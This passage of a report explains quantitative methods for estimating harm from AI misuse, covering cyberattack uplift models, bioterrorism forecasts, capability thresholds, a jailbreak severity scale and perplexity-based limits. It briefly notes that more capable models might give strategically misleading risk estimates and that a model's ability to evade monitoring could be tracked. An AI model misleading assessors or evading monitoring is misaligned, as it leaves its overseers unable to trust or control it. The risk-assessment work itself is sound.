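| Actors | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 37% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 32% |
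| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 | 100% |

AI makes no single parameter even twice as bad, but together the changes multiply the damage by 3.6. Dividing up the credit takes some care. Changing one parameter at a time would add $4 million, $12 million, $10 million and $5 million, which comes to $31 million, although the damage actually rises by $52 million. The rest comes from the parameters amplifying one another. Logarithms solve the problem by turning multiplication into addition:

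share of parameter i = log(ratio of i) ÷ log(total ratio)

For attempts, the share is log 1.6 ÷ log 3.6 ≈ 37 per cent. A defender could use these shares to choose a countermeasure. Cancelling AI's effect on the number of attempts would reduce the damage to $45 million, compared with $60 million for cancelling its effect on the number of actors.

The example also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. If safeguards stopped 70 per cent of them from using it, and those attackers carried on as they had without it, the damage would be about (0.3 × 72) + (0.7 × 20) = $35.6 million.

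### Turning test scores into parameters

The values in the "with AI" column are the hardest to estimate, because nobody can directly observe how a new model will change a criminal's success rate. Murray and colleagues rely on key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about a parameter. Trials comparing people with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a developer can run cheaply on every new model.

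Experts link the benchmark to the parameter. An assessor might ask them, "If this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group that uses the AI to develop the malware it needs?" The assessor repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draws a curve through the answers. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

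The experts answer in a Delphi process, in which they make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from one expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible totals.

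The ranges can matter more than the best guesses. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the mean

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If the damage from an attack is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000. An assessor who multiplied only the best guesses would report half the expected damage.

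### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 security experts for a Delphi study, and nine took part. These experts assessed only one scenario, in which criminals break into small companies, encrypt their data and threaten to publish it. Even this scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI ability.

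For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. A human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest uplift. The parameter that was the main cause varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. The estimates rose again for a future AI able to do every task in the benchmarks.

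The two exceptions were espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, where the expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the example above, narrowing the range to between $150,000 and $300,000 would cut the mean damage from $400,000 to about $208,000. The falls are therefore poor evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

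Humans and the language model both made estimates for the scenario of ransom attacks on small companies. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates of total uplift were much higher than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were right, and the model's estimates were similarly low for the other eight scenarios, the published uplift for those scenarios is too low.

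The human experts were not entirely reliable either. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline value, apparently without noticing. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wide ranges to reflect this, but others did not. The mean total risk lay above the middle half of the simulated values because a minority of very high draws accounted for much of the expected damage.

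Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first.

The results for "current" AI are also out of date. They assume a model that solves 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024. If METR's trend of time horizons doubling every 3.6 months held, time horizons grew about 15-fold between October 2025 and December 2026. Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 that benchmark saturation, where the best models solve nearly every task, was a growing problem. The study's estimates for saturated benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to late 2026 than its "current" ones. Once models saturate the benchmarks, the curves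 end, and assessors need to find harder tests and question experts again.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

A regulator may want to know the probability that AI has crossed a line that should trigger action, rather than the expected damage in dollars. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating this probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but to add up the damage from a scenario.

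One proposed threshold, given as an example, is the point at which AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or the threat shifts rapidly or dramatically. For phishing, the nodes might include how convincing the emails are, how well attackers can target people, how much of the work AI automates, and how good the countermeasures are.

A much smaller network, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works:

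| Quality of AI-written phishing | Email filters | Chance that attacks outpace defences |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 50% |
| Expert | Strong | 10% |
| Below expert | Weak | 10% |
| Below expert | Strong | 1% |

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI writes at expert level and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that filters are weak. Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives an 11 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a test then shows that the AI writes at expert level, only the top two rows remain possible, and the chance rises to 22 per cent. The assessor can also reason backwards from the outcome. If attacks did outpace defences, there would be an 80 per cent chance that the AI wrote at expert level.

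This approach can represent defenders directly, whereas SaferAI's cyber study left out how defenders might respond to AI. But each two-state influence added to a node doubles the number of probabilities it needs, so a node with ten influences needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

There is evidence for some of the nodes. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not show how much of the growth AI caused. Jackson and colleagues present their network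 as an illustration of the method and do not propose a definitive threshold.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Bioterrorism is so rare that an assessor has little evidence for estimating a baseline. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) still converts a hypothetical test result into an annual risk, for a scenario in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti multiplies six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

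In the hypothetical result, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that AI can help produce satisfactory attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. The table gives central estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, for the case where no new safeguards are added.

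| Estimate | Without these AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

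The ranges overlap so much that Righetti's upper value without the AI abilities, 1.4 per cent, is higher than the central estimate with them. However, the ratio between the columns may be less uncertain than the figures in them. For example, if an attack is more likely to become an epidemic than Righetti thinks, both columns rise together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of any human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, a broader category than attacks by lone individuals. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained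 several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the forecasts fell back close to the baseline with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

Because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the trial's results with the actual results. The superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, and their opinions converged.

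They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skills, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is plausible because an attacker also needs the intent and must avoid getting caught, so an assessor cannot simply multiply the baseline risk by the uplift in a trial. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that even a credible baseline is hard to establish, because biological data are uncertain and much laboratory skill is tacit.

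### Parameters that rise together

SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten parameters, which form 45 pairs that may be related. Murray and colleagues account for some of these links by asking experts to assume that the earlier stages of an attack have succeeded and that the AI has a particular benchmark score. They would also expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers, but they do not link these two parameters.

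In the earlier example, suppose AI turns out to be either very useful to criminals or nearly useless, with equal probability. If it is very useful, 1,600 actors succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the expected damage is $160 million. If it is nearly useless, 800 actors succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the expected damage is $16 million. The averages are still 1,200 actors and 3 per cent, but the overall expected damage is $88 million instead of $72 million. An assessor could add this link between the number of actors and their success rate to the model, but would then have to estimate its strength as well. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that this extra uncertainty can defeat the purpose of adding the link.

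Rare, very large losses cause a similar underestimate. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs $150 million. The average is about $250,000, but an expert who knew only of ordinary attacks would estimate $100,000. With 288 successful attacks a year, a $150 million loss would happen about once every three and a half years. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

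The links between benchmarks and harm are even weaker. Cybench and BountyBench test technical hacking. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for the ability to trick people, so they used hacking scores as evidence of that ability too. Yet the scenario with the largest uplift was phishing by amateurs, which depends mainly on tricking people.

The total also omits any routes to harm that nobody modelled, so it tends to be a lower bound. The standard formula for combining alternative routes includes a "leak" term for unlisted ones, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

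### A baseline that disappears

Measuring uplift requires a comparison with attacks that do not involve AI. These are becoming harder to identify because criminals now use AI for ordinary tasks such as translation and programming, and incident records often omit this. SaferAI's baseline relies mostly on data from before criminals widely used AI. Those data will become less relevant as defences and criminal methods change for reasons unrelated to AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that eventually only experiments with recruited participants, some of whom work without AI, will be able to measure uplift.

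Instead of estimating harm scenario by scenario, developers can compare a new model with existing ones, but this can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model raises the risk by 20 per cent over the last, each increase may look too small to cause alarm. After five models, the risk is about 2.5 times the original level (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

### Checking estimates without disasters

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic against decades of records, as an insurer can with a flood model. Waiting for enough cases would defeat the purpose of the estimate. By the 3/n rule, 50 years without such an epidemic would show only that the annual risk was below about 6 per cent. Righetti's two central estimates, 0.15 and 1.0 per cent, are both far below that. Another ten years without an epidemic would hardly help to choose between them, because the probability of that happening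 is 98.5 per cent under the lower estimate and 90 per cent under the higher one.

Researchers can still check parts of the calculation. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber scenario before sending it to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and one scenario. Murray and colleagues also found that their simulated experts gave similar answers whether they used Cybench or BountyBench scores. The answers were consistent but could still be inaccurate, since the same language model could make the same mistake twice. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is partly circular, and that more capable models might give strategically misleading answers.

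Cybercrime offers better tests because attacks happen every day. SaferAI predicts in one scenario that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it did not appear, the model would need revision. An increase would be weaker evidence for the model, because AI and criminal methods are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking, so that nobody can adjust the predictions afterwards.

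### Why publish such uncertain numbers?

Murray and colleagues respond to these objections by arguing that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Suppose one expert expects $30 million of damage a year and another expects $120 million. If they used only words, both might call the risk "significant" and believe they agree. If they compare their parameters, they may find that they differ only in the number of attempted attacks, which one estimates to be four times as high as the other does. They can then look for records of attempted attacks instead of arguing about AI in general.

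A regulator or developer may later quote the $30 million or the $120 million without mentioning that the experts disagreed. Whewell described operators of offshore platforms using QRA in much this way. Jackson and colleagues suggest instead that assessors build several models with different assumptions and check whether the possible safeguards rank in the same order in each. The two experts' estimates would produce the same ranking here, because halving the success rate reduces expected harm more than cutting the damage per attack by a fifth, whichever expert is right about the number of attempts.

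## What has been proposed in place of expected harm?

To calculate the expected harm from a model, an assessor has to estimate how many people will misuse it, how often it will fail and how much harm each failure will do. AI developers have mostly avoided these estimates and instead set limits on what a model can do. Some other proposals still use probabilities but focus on the worst outcomes, while others try to replace probabilities with proof.

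### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a developer might tighten its security once a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. METR proposed policies based on such thresholds in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes the usual steps in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The developer names the serious risks, sets thresholds, tests whether the model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm.

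To apply the threshold, the developer needs a test for each dangerous ability but does not need a list of the products that other companies will build. Much of the appeal is that the developer can apply the threshold before anyone has used the model.

However, the test measures only a source of risk, so Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. Suppose two models can both write working malware. Only 200 vetted security firms can use the first, while anyone can download the second. Both have crossed the same threshold, but criminals can get the second far more easily.

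Thresholds, such as those for weapons or hacking, also miss harm that requires no dangerous ability. In the earlier example of a billion daily conversations, health advice caused ten harmful events a day because 100 million people asked for it and the model was occasionally wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assessed AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* and found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. If a threshold is only a phrase such as "significant help to novices", two people can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed it.

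### Safety margins

A developer can also try to keep a wide safety margin between a model's measured ability and the level that would be dangerous, much as an engineer designs a crane to hold several times its permitted load.

Suppose a developer decides that an agent with a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous, and measures a horizon of 25 hours in its newest model. The safety margin is then fourfold. But ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error could change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true margin might be only 1.7. Customers with better tools than the testers had may also get more out of the model. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a new model will reach 100 hours in about seven months.

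Even an accurate margin would not rule out harm, because a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a 25-hour horizon will sometimes complete a 100-hour task.

A margin does not require a list of uses or a probability, but somebody has to decide what level of ability is dangerous. That decision depends on at least one scenario for how the ability would cause harm and on how good the defences are. A margin for hacking also does not protect against a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

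The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model block many requests that are probably harmless, because filters that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would let more of the dangerous ones through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin wider than for earlier models, so the filters also block more legitimate security work.

### Severity scores for jailbreaks

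A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating for jailbreaks in November 2026. The rating is based on how much ability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how broad its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the 0 to 10 scale that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

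Anthropic had published a similar draft scale in early July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It applies to cyberattacks and has four parts:

| Part of the score | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on |
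| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, and the scoring stops. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level, up to CJS-4. The assessor may then raise the level but may not lower it. For example, the assessor might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

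Anthropic's scale measures a jailbreak's uplift over the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. If several companies released models that could all find a new kind of flaw, a jailbreak of any one of them might score low, even though attackers as a whole would have more help than before.

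Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so the levels cannot be added like ordinary numbers. If each level were five times as serious as the one before, one jailbreak at CJS-4 would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. Because the four parts are added together, a powerful technique that few people can find may also get the same total as a weaker one that is already public.

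The assessor does not have to know who will use a jailbreak or against whom, since the breadth score roughly covers that. But the scale applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, not to accidents. It also leaves out the number of attackers, so converting a score into expected harm requires more information.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Capability thresholds require a separate test for each danger. OpenAI has proposed limits based on one general measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage contains N tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at each point. Then

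log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower is better. Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because they measure it on the model that comes out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge quantity of text.

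Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would let developers pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, and that they suggest perplexity as the shared measure. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

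Perplexity has some advantages. Developers can measure it for any language model without knowing the model's uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on perplexity would also cover more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

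It can also reveal sudden changes. Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. The first is that perplexity does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for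 OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Even honest developers may get figures that can't be compared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score depends on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total −log p of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters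 instead would solve this problem, but scores would still depend on the data.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

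Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit would stretch a year's progress to at most about 23 months (16 to 34 months given the interval), though Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers to them. OpenAI's history is less favourable to a limit. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

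Kaplan would keep the measure and track three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These fill some of the gaps, and the ability to evade monitoring is closer to a hazard than perplexity. None of them measures harm, so a regulator would still have to judge how dangerous each level is.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

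Banks and insurers often care less about their average loss than about a loss large enough to ruin them. One of their measures is value at risk (VaR), the smallest amount that losses will stay within with a stated probability. If L is the loss over a year, the 99 per cent VaR is the smallest x for which

P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.99

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in outcomes beyond a chosen probability level. The 99 per cent ES, for example, is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.

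Suppose that in a given year a model has a 99 per cent chance of causing no loss, a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a $100 million loss, and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.009 × $100 million) + (0.001 × $100 billion) | $100.9 million |
| 99% VaR | There is already a 99% chance of no loss | $0 |
| 99% ES | (0.9 × $100 million) + (0.1 × $100 billion) | about $10.1 billion |

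The last row uses 0.9 and 0.1 because nine-tenths of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes cost $100 million and the other tenth cost $100 billion.

A developer that reported only VaR at the 99 per cent level could truthfully give a figure of zero for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The figure would still be zero if the disaster cost $100 trillion. Raising the level to 99.95 per cent would increase VaR for the $100 billion disaster from zero to $100 billion. ES takes account of the size of the disaster, and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has chosen it over VaR for rules on trading losses.

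VaR is also unsuitable for adding up risk across many deployments. If two independent deployments each have the losses above, each has a 99 per cent VaR of zero. But the chance that neither causes a loss is 0.99², or about 98 per cent, so their combined 99 per cent VaR is $100 million. A regulator who approved each deployment because its VaR was zero would miss this combined risk. ES does not have this fault, because the ES of the combined losses is never more than the sum of the separate ES figures.

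Both measures still require a complete list of scenarios. A complete list may matter even more for ES than for the mean, because ES depends almost entirely on the rarest events. If the probability of the $100 billion loss were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, ES would double to about $20 billion. If the assessor had missed that scenario and assumed no loss in its place, ES would be only $90 million.

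### When the average does not exist

Losses from some kinds of disaster have such heavy tails that the mean is infinite, which leaves an assessor with no expected harm to report. Suppose that AI accidents cost at least $1 million each, and that the chance of one costing more than x is

P(L > x) = ($1 million ÷ x)ᵃ

When a = 1, an accident ten times as large is ten times as rare. Accidents costing between $1 million and $10 million then add about $2.3 million to the mean. Each further tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The mean is finite only if a is greater than 1. It is $11 million at a = 1.1 but infinite at a = 0.9, and an assessor with few past accidents to study could not tell those two values apart.

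Expected shortfall (ES) is infinite whenever the mean is, because it is an average over the same tail. Value at risk (VaR) remains finite, at $100 million for the 99 per cent level when a = 1, but it does not measure the losses beyond that threshold.

Real losses have a ceiling because the amount that can be destroyed is limited. The mean is therefore finite, but it may depend mostly on the ceiling the assessor chooses. With a = 0.5, raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the mean from about $2 billion to about $20 billion per accident. Better records of ordinary accidents would hardly help the assessor choose between these ceilings.

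### Asking insurers to price a disaster

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The proposal is modeled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program's data call, through which the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office collects information from insurers.

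In such an exercise, officials might describe an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospitals in three states and ask each insurer what it would have to pay. Insurers know which hospitals they cover and for how much, so they can estimate this loss without knowing how likely the attack is. Officials could also learn from the answers that one faulty model would lead to claims on thousands of policies at once. No single policyholder could detect this kind of common-cause failure.

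To set a full price, insurers also need to know how likely an attack is. If an attack would cost them $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, they need to collect at least $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, they need only $1 million. An exercise can make the $10 billion estimate more reliable, but it does little to improve the estimate of the probability, and it covers only insured losses in scenarios that officials choose.

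Insurers also lose nothing if they misprice a hypothetical policy. In another article for the same outlet, Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk when they assess AI developers. Insurers would then have a stronger reason to be careful, but they would face the same shortage of data.

### Proofs of safety

Proving that an event cannot happen would avoid the need to estimate a small probability. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for other events. One fixed requirement is the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

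To prove that an AI system is safe, an engineer would need a precise statement of what the system must never do, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a demonstration that the system, as described, cannot do it. A successful proof would cover every input, including those nobody foresaw, so it would suit unbounded uses better than any test. Testing every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

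Current models lack the second item in a usable form. An engineer can write down all of a model's weights and the arithmetic the model performs on them, but nobody designed those weights to do particular jobs. Touzet and colleagues explain that training fits the weights to data in a process with billions or trillions of dimensions, so the developer has no blueprint of the model's internal logic. They therefore call for research into AI with parts that engineers can understand and verify, to make hard guarantees possible for the most severe risks.

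The precise statement is also difficult to write. A rule such as "never state a dose above 40 milligrams" is easy to express in mathematics, but "never help a criminal" is not, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails shows. The description of the surroundings can also be wrong, and then the proof may not apply to the real world.

Engineers can already prove some things about the ordinary software around a model. In the Utah acne service, for example, an engineer could prove that the software only sends pharmacies prescriptions for medicines on the permitted list, whatever the AI writes. The proof would also hold for the next version of the AI, but it would not show that the patient has acne.

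## How much risk from one model is tolerable, and what do the rules require?

Deciding whether a developer may release a model requires both an estimate of the model's risk and a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Industrial regulators have set numerical limits on risk, but each limit applies to a single site.

### Britain's limit for accidents with many deaths

Britain's limits on individual risk protect each worker or neighbour, but do not restrict how many people may die in one accident. In 2001 HSE proposed a separate limit, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", meaning an activity that assessors treat as a whole when they estimate its risk. HSE's examples are all of one company's chemical units on a site, a cross-country pipeline,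 and a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

The number came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where several industrial installations stood near a large population. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the resulting limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

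HSE later extended this single point to a line on the FN curve, in guidance it has since withdrawn. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain that each tenfold increase in deaths requires a tenfold lower frequency. The line is therefore

F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N

which gives 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, where the chart ends.

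Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, often see companies misapply these limits. Some divide the limit on individual risk by the number of people exposed, but the limit for one person does not depend on how many others are exposed. Others compare a single accident scenario with a limit meant for the whole site. If a site has ten scenarios that could each kill 50 people, and each is just within the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the site's total risk of such an accident is about 1 in 500 a year.

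The usual remedy is to allow each scenario a tenth of the site's limit, assuming that a site could have about ten comparable major accidents. Stanley and colleagues call this rule "very generic". It would be harder to defend for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows how many scenarios should share the limit.

### Dividing the limit among deployments

A regulator who applied the British limit separately to each deployment would make the same mistake on a larger scale. If a model had 10,000 deployments, each at the limit, there would be an average of 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 such accidents a year. These would kill at least 100 people a year on average, although every safety case would show that its deployment complied.

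The limit therefore has to apply to something larger than a single deployment. Suppose 20 developers each have five models in service, and each model has 10,000 deployments. The table shows what a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would allow at each level.

| The limit applies to | Accidents allowed across all models | Allowance for one model, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployment | 200 a year | 2 a year |
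| Each model | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| Each developer | 1 in 250 years | 1 in 25,000 years |
| All models together | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |

A model somewhat resembles the pipeline in HSE's definition, since one company controls it and it reaches many places. But if each model had its own limit, a developer could double its allowance by selling two slightly different versions. A limit for each developer would prevent this, but the total allowance would still grow with the number of developers.

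Only a limit covering all models together would cap the total risk. A regulator would then have to divide that limit among developers and reduce existing developers' shares whenever a new one arrived. Equal shares would also make little sense if one model had a billion users and another had a thousand.

### Absolute risk, added risk and benefits

A limit can apply to the whole risk of an event or only to the risk that AI adds. Righetti's central estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a small group were 0.15 per cent without certain AI abilities and 1.0 per cent with them. The British limit of 1 in 5,000 is 0.02 per cent, so the risk would be more than seven times the limit even without those abilities. If that limit applied to the whole risk, developers could not meet it, however careful they were.

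A limit on added risk avoids this problem. By Righetti's estimates, AI would add 0.85 percentage points, more than 40 times the British figure. That estimate assumes a hypothetical test result and no new safeguards, and it covers AI in general, so it does not show that any particular model's risk is intolerable.

The developer must also decide what to compare the model with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses letting them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a model with a dangerous ability and without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. It might then lower the safeguards it required.

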